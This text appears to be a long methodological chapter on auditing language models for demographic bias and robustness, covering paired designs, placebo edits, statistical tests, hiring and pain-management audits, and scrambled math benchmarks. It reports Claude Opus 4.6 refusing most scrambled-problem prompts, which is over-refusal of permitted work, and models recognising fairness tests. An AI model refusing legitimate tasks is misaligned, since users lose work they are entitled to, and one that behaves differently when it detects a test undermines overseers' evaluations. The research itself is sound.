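The logit difference shows a shift equally well on every prompt. But it ignores all tokens except the two it compares, so it can stay constant while the model becomes much more likely to refuse. Recording the probability of every option reveals that change, but probabilities barely move when the model is already confident. Both measures require access to the model's scores, and they work best when the answer comes in the first token.

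Comparing a model's yes-or-no decisions doesn't require access to its logits, but it misses shifts too small to change the decision. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the logit difference in favour of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the logit differences were usually far from zero.

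Ratings have a similar weakness if the model uses only a narrow part of the scale. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places on traits such as the intelligence of their residents. GPT-6 Luna had a bias score near zero because it kept its ratings close to 5.0. When the prompt gave coordinates, reversing the scale raised the model's refusal rate on intelligence from 10% to 61%. Experimenters need to count refusals separately, because they would miss this change if they dropped refusals from the analysis.

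For longer replies, another model usually does the grading, and it can add its own errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the grader's instructions changed which response it usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that a grader's bias cancels out of a comparison if it is the same on both sides. It won't cancel if the edit changes something that affects the grader's judgement, such as the length of the reply. The result also depends on which text is graded. When Gan and colleagues required both a fixed choice and an explanation, the two gave different verdicts on bias in 34.2% of responses.

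### Why pairing helps

Suppose the experimenter rates 400 applications under both names and finds a mean difference of 0.05 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error, which measures how far the mean would typically vary from one sample of applications to another, is

0.5 / √400 = 0.025

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.001 to 0.099, and just excludes zero.

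Now suppose an analyst treats the same ratings as two independent groups of 400, each with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error becomes

√(1.0²/400 + 1.0²/400) ≈ 0.071

The interval then runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, which includes zero, so the effect can't be distinguished from noise. Two independent groups would need 3,200 applications each to match the precision of the 400 pairs.

Pairing helps because ratings vary far more between applications than between the two versions of one application. A strong application gets a high rating under either name, and subtracting one rating from the other removes this shared effect of quality. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the differences as s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B, where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings and r is the correlation between them. Here r is 0.875, but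 if it were zero, pairing would not reduce the variance.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this by comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one with averaged answers 2 to 4.

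### The noise floor

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the edit changed the answer. Sampling alone can produce flips. If a model answers yes to a prompt 70% of the time at random, two runs of that prompt disagree with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

If a model answers yes in 70% of runs, a name swap with no effect would have a flip rate of 42%. A swap that raised the chance of a yes to 80% would have a lower flip rate, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%. The experimenter needs to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly to measure how often answers flip by chance, and should compare the rates of yes answers as well as counting flips.

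Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero just to reduce noise. The model would then always pick the most probable token, which changes the behaviour under study. If a swap lowered the chance of a yes from 70% to 60%, the model at temperature zero would answer yes both times, hiding the effect. Averaging repeated answers or reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem.

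Commercial services may also give different answers to the same input at temperature zero. Gan and colleagues compared three wordings of the same question with three identical calls. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases across wordings and in 6.3% across identical calls, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording occurred even when the wording stayed the same.

### Placebo edits

When decoding is truly deterministic, identical prompts always give identical answers, so repeating a prompt adds no information. But a model that is nearly tied between answers may still switch after any small edit. A placebo edit, which should not affect the answer, measures this sensitivity and is also useful with random sampling.

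Yang and colleagues ran this comparison on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 14.9% of questions. Paraphrasing one sentence changed them on 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference but statistically significant at the 5% level.

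The placebo has to match the size of the edit because larger paraphrases can flip more answers. In a separate test on medical triage questions, answers about whether patients could manage at home flipped 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase each text until it had changed about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. For a one-token gender swap, the placebo might change "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". Matching was harder for heavy rewrites. When the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the placebos came within half a percentage point of the target.

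They then repeated an earlier study of gender and writing style in triage, using two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than the placebo, and all 5 involved adding colourful language to the smaller model's prompts. When compared only with repeated runs, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed effects larger than the sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significantly larger than the placebo's. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap.

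Gender may still affect the models despite these results, because most of the tests measure whether an edit changes answers more than a paraphrase does, whatever the direction of the change. Suppose a name swap lowers every rating by 0.05, while paraphrases raise or lower individual ratings by 0.3 at random. The swap puts one group at a consistent disadvantage, even though the paraphrases cause larger changes. To test for discrimination, the experimenter should compare average signed changes, as Yang and colleagues did to find the effect on professors and nurses.

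A placebo can also have its own effect. Rewording a patient's description may make the symptoms sound more serious, and comparing against that rewording would then understate the effect of the targeted edit.

### Planted effects

A test that finds nothing may simply be unable to find anything. To check, an experimenter can insert a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients:

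| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis can't distinguish the two smallest from zero. It could therefore miss disparities as small as those in dispute, which were below 0.1.

Planting a disparity in the results tests the analysis, but not whether the model detects the edit. To test detection, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one. Kaplan planted the effect in the model by fine-tuning it on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference.

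### Related prompts and repeated tests

The standard error of 0.025 applies to 400 unrelated applications. If the experimenter instead made the 400 pairs from 40 applications, using ten pairs of names for each, the ten differences from one application would probably resemble each other. If their correlation were 0.3, the variance of the mean would be 3.7 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.3). The standard error would rise to about 0.048, and the difference of 0.05 would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

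Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Kaplan uses six paraphrases of each question and accounts for this grouping by resampling whole questions, so that all six paraphrases are included or left out together.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. With 36 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0014 here. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method for their 36 comparisons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / 36, and accepts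 that result and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a small study. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that most of their tests had only a 14–53% chance of detecting effects of the size they had observed, so their null results don't rule out effects of that size.

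An equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, the experimenter sets upper and lower limits on the effects that would be negligible. Two tests then check whether the effect is below the upper limit and above the lower one. With a 5% threshold for each test, both pass when the 90% confidence interval falls entirely between the limits.

The 400 unrelated pairs pass the equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 rating points. Their 90% interval runs from 0.009 to 0.091, so the name has an effect, but it is smaller than the margin. The clustered version's interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13. This shows neither that the name has an effect nor that any effect is small enough to ignore, so the experimenter needs more applications.

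Vohra and Ravikiran faced the same situation when they tested for a ranking penalty against Black applicants. They set the margin at 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking disparity in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their first 150 sets of four job applications could not rule out a penalty of up to 0.174 positions. After seeing this result, they decided to add 600 sets, and they disclosed that they had done so. The upper limit then fell to 0.052, below the margin. They did not add sets for lending or medical triage, where the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as the margin remains possible there.

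## Testing whether a model treats people differently

In a paired audit, researchers submit the same case to a model twice, changing only the description of the person, and compare the two decisions. Economists developed this design to study employers, and most audits of language models still follow it closely.

### The résumé experiment

Researchers can't tell from hiring records whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Some researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews instead, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided both problems by using résumés instead of actors.

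In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. At each level, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. The names came from Massachusetts birth records. The researchers also asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome that were statistically distinctive but not widely recognised as Black.

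Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

An employer would probably notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the résumés sent to each employer differed and the comparison relied on random assignment. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so an auditor can send it the same résumé under both names and compare the answers one pair at a time.

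### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 treated job candidates differently by race. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four candidates for each. Each model answered yes or no to a phone interview for all 24,024 candidates, once with a Black name and once with a White name. Each candidate's education, work history, age and gender stayed the same.

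GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both versions the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. Pairs with matching answers affect both interview rates equally, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If neither group had an advantage, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be as likely to favour one name as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

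(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Subtracting 1 corrects for the counts being whole numbers and makes little difference here. The test treats all pairs as unrelated, although four came from each advertisement, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements. This gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

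None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names at the 5% level, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those results survive a Bonferroni correction. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women. The table shows six of the models, with positive gaps favouring White names or men:

| Model | Share of yes answers | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
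|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences may be noise, since Gao and colleagues don't report rerunning identical prompts, and commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

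The size of a gap also depends on how it is expressed. GPT-3.5-turbo's interview rates were roughly 92% for White names and 90% for Black names, so it rejected Black names about a quarter more often (10% against 8%). Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a group's selection rate raises suspicion if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. GPT-3.5-turbo passes easily with a ratio of about 98%, while the 67% ratio in the 2004 experiment would fail. But the rule compares outcomes across whole groups, so passing it doesn't excuse treating identical applications differently.

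Gao and colleagues think newer methods of training models after their initial training on text explain the reversal, but they did not test this. The comparison between generations also depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the study.

### Ratings, decisions and rankings

A second hiring audit from 2026 found no reliable differences. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and covered lending and medical triage as well as hiring. They wanted to check a result from charitable aid, where models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

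Each domain had 12 profiles, each presented under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. The three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) gave 36 planned comparisons, none of which was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

The study rules out some penalties against Black applicants more firmly than others. In every domain, their ratings were as high as White applicants' or slightly higher, and the 95% intervals rule out a penalty of more than 0.015 points. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the interval rules out a penalty of more than half a percentage point. For rankings, the study rules out a penalty of 0.067 positions in hiring but could miss one that small in lending or triage.

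The two audits conflict less than their main results suggest. Both tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. Vohra and Ravikiran collected only 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions from it for each racial group, so a gap of that size would amount to about one decision.

List order affected the rankings about as much as any demographic difference, and perhaps more. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order, but this effect could look like racial bias in an audit that always listed the White candidate first.

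One rewording of the instructions had an effect of only 0.01 rating points for Black names after the scheduling error described in the previous section was corrected. The error had made this look like a penalty of 0.32 points.

### Pain management

Doctors in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on medical text might do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own. They also tested 14 of those models on 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the patient's race or only suggested it through a name.

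None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, equivalence tests ruled out differences in rated pain larger than about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid decisions, they could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in some configurations. Six comparisons were significant under a weaker correction, applied to each configuration separately. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

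The pilot had a flaw that would have hidden any bias in the pain ratings. Its cases included the patient's own rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating, so the models had to judge pain from the patient's behaviour and symptoms.

Young and Matthews also used two names for each group in their own cases. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but most of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker, which averaged 7.67. The other fifteen names averaged between 7.73 and 7.83, including 7.77 for Todd Walsh, the second White male name. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the result would have looked like a racial difference. Young and Matthews did not formally test these small differences, but the example shows why an audit needs several names per group.

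Differences between models were far larger than differences between patients. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. One Gemma model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than on the researchers' own computer. The two setups differed in numerical precision, software and prompt format, so the cause is unclear.

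### Why audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different generations of models. In medicine, an earlier study found differences between racial and gender groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Young and Matthews used the same 50 cases and found no such differences in current models. An audit of one model is weak evidence about later models, and the Gemma result shows that it may not even apply to the same model running elsewhere.

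A model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another, so an audit's result also depends on which questions the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identical résumés and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models generally rated women as more qualified and were about 14% more likely to hire them, but most offered them less money. The pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across industries.

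Vohra and Ravikiran may have failed to reproduce the reversal between ratings and rankings because they allowed tied ranks, while the charitable aid study forced models to choose an order. The reversal may also depend on something in the aid study's materials. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran those materials on their own five models, both effects were in the same direction as in the original study, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

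Simple prompts can also miss behaviour that appears with realistic ones. Gao and colleagues gave their models a short structured profile and allowed only a one-word answer, whereas a real screening system might also receive a full résumé, a company description and instructions from a recruiter. Karvonen and Marks found that adding such details brought out gaps that simpler prompts had not shown. The section on editing activations covers their study.

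A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. To measure this, Vohra and Ravikiran started a new session, showed each model a request it had already answered, and asked what the request was for. When the request was to rank one application under four names associated with different races, the models always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When they answered in their own words, they described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests.

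The models had also given all four candidates the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal ranks needn't mean they were hiding a preference. Because equal ranks are a sensible response to otherwise identical applications, this comparison can't show whether the models would prefer one group in a less obvious test.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built a disguised version in which the four applications differed in quality. Across many sets, applicants of each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position in the set. When the models answered freely, they described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests. When they chose from a list of possible answers, the figure was 70%, but it was also 74% for similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably suggested the answer.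 The disguise seems to have worked, although these answers show only how a model describes a request, not what influenced its earlier decision.

Both Gao and colleagues and Young and Matthews used names from the 2004 experiment, which models have probably encountered in training. Neither study reports checking whether the models recognised the test from the names.

### What a name changes

A model that penalises the name "Lakisha Washington" may be responding to the social class or age that the name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between callbacks for a first name and the average education of mothers who gave their children that name. Their finding concerns employers in two cities, and a model may draw different inferences. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their names don't separate race from class. They also acknowledge that they did not measure how well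 the models recognised the race each name suggested, and a model that didn't recognise it would appear unbiased.

A deeper objection is that no better choice of names could isolate race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the usual account of an audit treats race as a trait that can change while everything else about a person stays fixed. If race is instead a social category, created by a history that includes slavery and segregation, it also affects what the other details mean. For example, an employer who knows that segregated cities neglected Black schools may read the same high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé. The two applicants then differ in more than race, even if their résumés match word for word.

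Kohler-Hausmann still considers audits valuable, arguing that they reveal discrimination because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. That agreement is a moral judgement, which an experiment can't establish. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for a job, wearing identical skirts. If the employer rejects only the man, whether that is discrimination depends on what one thinks workplaces may fairly expect men and women to wear.

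The main reply is that an audit changes what the decision-maker perceives, not the applicant's actual race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose defining the cause as the perceived trait. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner adds that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, reach a similar position by dividing race into elements, some of which researchers can change. One of their two recommended designs measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, such as a name.

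Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that this shifts the problem to what perceiving race includes. They cite studies in which Black names led people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. If those assumptions are part of perceiving someone as Black, removing them from the estimate removes part of the effect of race. Researchers who remove them anyway are judging which responses count as discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want them to state and defend that judgement.

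Any reliable difference in a language model's output is an effect of the changed tokens, but calling it "the effect of race" is still open to objection. Suppose the gap disappears when the auditor uses Black and White names that suggest the same social class. The model may be responding to class and not race. Or it may associate Black names with poverty and penalise applicants for it, which is a form of racial bias. Both explanations fit the same data. Auditors should therefore report which names they used, what else those names might suggest, and why the applicants deserved equal treatment.

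### Name swaps and counterfactual fairness

A name swap also differs from a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, called counterfactual fairness. It requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group, allowing for everything else that would then have been different. Formally, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

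P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the person's group and X is the rest of the application. U stands for background factors that the group doesn't affect. The calculation infers U from the actual application, sets A to the other group, recomputes everything that depends on A, and then makes the decision again.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) says that paired résumés match this definition almost directly. That is true only if group membership affects nothing else on the résumé that the model uses. Suppose barriers to employment reduce the experience of every member of group B by two years, so a group B applicant with three years would have had five as a member of group A. One model gives 10 points per year of experience and ignores names. Another infers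 the group from the name and adds the two missing years for members of group B.

| Model | Actual applicant: group B, 3 years | Name swap: group A name, 3 years | Counterfactual: group A, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts experience only | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Adds 2 years for group B | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The model that ignores names passes the paired audit but is not counterfactually fair. A paired audit would show a 20-point bias towards group B in the model that adds two years, even though that model is counterfactually fair. Neither test can therefore replace the other. If a company compensates for past barriers, either in the score or by changing decision thresholds, a name swap will probably detect the adjustment.

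Counterfactual fairness also requires much more knowledge. The auditor has to know that the barriers set the applicant back two years rather than one or none, and no application contains that information. A name swap doesn't require this kind of model of society, so it is far easier to run, but it can't detect unfairness that has already shaped the résumé.

Some versions of the criterion count only certain paths from group to decision. A Phenomenal World article (2019) on these path-specific methods describes how an analyst sorts the effects of race by their paths through a causal diagram and decides which paths are fair. In the example, the model that counts only experience passes if the analyst accepts experience as a fair path, even though the barriers reduced it, and fails otherwise.

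## Testing whether answers survive changes that should not matter

Changing the name in a hiring audit is one of many edits that should not affect a model's answer. Researchers test robustness the same way, by changing an irrelevant detail in a question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Much of this work uses mathematics problems because each has one right answer that software can check.

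### Which edits should change the answer

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to predict which olympiad problems a model will stop solving correctly after edits that preserve the answer. The six kinds of edit are rewording the problem, renaming its variables, moving the same mathematics to a different setting, adding irrelevant information, adding typing errors, and making changes that call for expert knowledge, such as relying on an unstated convention.

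Other edits should change the answer in a known way. Doubling every price in a shopping problem should double the bill, and deleting a necessary number should make the model reply that it can't solve the problem. A study needs some of these edits too, because a model that recognised a famous problem and recited its answer could pass every rewording test but would fail if a number changed.

Ishraq and colleagues tested two models on contest problems with an added premise that contradicted the rest. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 replies, and it gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. A small Qwen model usually kept reasoning until it reached the length limit. Golsefid found a similar weakness on grade-school problems. Four models detected over 90% of the questions that lacked essential information. But the three commercial models detected impossible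 premises only 7–8% of the time, and otherwise tended to do the arithmetic and return a number. The smallest model, phi4-mini, detected them 47% of the time.

### Random edits and the worst case

If 1% of the possible rewordings of a problem make a model fail, a test with 20 random rewordings will miss all of them 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An adversarial search looks for them deliberately, using a program that tries many small edits, keeps those that make the right answer less likely, and edits them further. If the program has access to the model's weights, it can use gradients to predict which edits will lower the probability of the right answer most.

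The same model could therefore score 99% on random rewordings and 0% in the worst case. The average is more useful for ordinary users, provided the random edits resemble what those users write. The worst case matters more when someone is trying to make the model fail.

Worst-case scores also pick up noise. The competition calls an answer fragile if any one kind of edit lowers the model's accuracy by 25 percentage points or more. Suppose a model solves a problem 95% of the time however it is worded, and the experimenter collects eight answers for each of six kinds of edit. The chance of two or more errors among eight answers is about 5.7%. The chance of this happening for at least one of the six is

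1 − (1 − 0.057)⁶ ≈ 30%

Nearly a third of such problems would look fragile even if no edit had any effect. Retesting the worst edit on fresh samples would expose most of these false alarms.

The largest drop may also come from an edit that should change the answer. The competition's worst-case rule includes one such edit, the contradictory premise. In the organisers' olympiad sample, Ishraq and colleagues found that this edit determined 43% of the fragile labels, while surface edits such as typing errors determined 10% or less. The estimate comes from only seven problems, but it suggests that a score described as robustness to rewording may mostly measure whether a model checks a problem's premises.

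### Grade-school problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known robustness test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates, and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and new numbers lowered accuracy more than new names. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

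Chance alone could explain some of the evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100 and found that one model's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points and another's by about 15. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would have a standard error of 4 points on each set, so its best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

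An added clause that is meant to be irrelevant can reasonably be read as relevant. If a problem asks how many apples a grocer can sell and mentions that five are bruised, a model could reasonably subtract five. An edit like this tests both whether the model can reason and whether its judgement of what is relevant matches the test writer's.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison on 20 of the open-weight models. They fitted this equation to each model's answers, where p is the probability of a correct answer:

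log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × variant

Each problem has its own baseline, a, because the variants of one problem tend to be easy or hard together. The term "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, so b measures the effect of the new names and numbers. The estimate of b differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. With only 100 original problems, the test could have missed smaller drops in the other 12.

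Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder even though the edits were meant to be irrelevant. Once they accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Further tests pointed to different causes in different models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote code to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b's drop appeared only with the original prompt format and had little to do with the size of the numbers, which fits the suspicion that the model had learned patterns from the published problems.

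Accuracy drops much less in newer models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the modified versions. The model solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the modified version in 5, which accounts for the 1.3-point drop. The drop is statistically significant by McNemar's test, used in the hiring audit above. But the pairs came from only about 100 original problems, so the evidence for a real drop is weaker than the test suggests.

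As in that audit, some changes cancel out in the net figure. When Kutakh had the same model write a program for each problem, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, only slightly more than before. But 31 answers became wrong and 14 became correct, so nearly twice as many results changed as before.

Irrelevant information also lowers scores less in newer models. Golsefid added it to the same 100 GSM8K problems and scored answers so that larger edits counted for more. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, scored 0.68, compared with 0.89 on the unedited problems. Two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 0.95 or higher, almost the same as on the unedited problems. Typing errors can still reduce accuracy in older models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even though the model reasoned step by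 step.

### Scrambled competition problems

Recent models solve almost all grade-school problems, so challenging them requires harder problems or harsher edits. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It applies 13 text changes that a program can reverse exactly to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American contest for school students. Some changes reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others mix in a second problem or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. For nearly all 13 changes, the prompt explains the rule and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it.

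GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Among the open-weight models, Nemotron-7B's accuracy fell by 53% and Qwen3-30B's by 47%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, which seems to place it with the weakest models.

But Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's drop to refusals rather than poor reasoning. Claude declined most prompts that required manipulating individual symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its safeguards, though they did not test this. Replies that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B produced 27,000 tokens on average and solved none.

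A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these failures. Here are three hypothetical models, each given 100 scrambled problems:

| Model | Refused | Ran out of tokens | Restored the text wrongly | Made a mathematical error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 48 | 48 |

All three score 48%, but A needs a change to its refusal behaviour, B might improve with a higher token limit, and C makes mathematical errors. Leaving out refusals would raise A's score to 96%, but that figure could also mislead, because A may have refused problems it would have got wrong. Reporting both scores and the number of refusals avoids this problem. A user who needs an answer is no better off with a refusal than with an error they notice, but an error they miss could be worse than either.

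It is also debatable whether scrambling should make no difference. Golikov and colleagues argue that it leaves the difficulty constant, because the mathematics stays the same, the prompt gives the rule for restoring the text, and a person could do so with pen and paper. But the model now has to restore the text as well as solve the problem, and mistakes in restoring it can ruin the solution. In their own tests, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid.

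Golikov and colleagues tried to remove this complication by asking models to solve several ordinary problems in one reply and scoring only the last. All the open-weight models did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. This shows that a model's earlier reasoning can interfere with later work, but the test doesn't measure how often the models misread the scrambled text. An experimenter could measure that by asking only for the restored problem and comparing it with the original. Double negations and renamed terms require little or no decoding, and every model handled them relatively well. The large drops are therefore better evidence that models struggle with unusual text than that their mathematical reasoning is fragile.

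### A guarantee for nearby inputs

Even after many tests, an untested edit might still change the answer. For classifiers that take numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image, randomised smoothing can rule this out for all sufficiently small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

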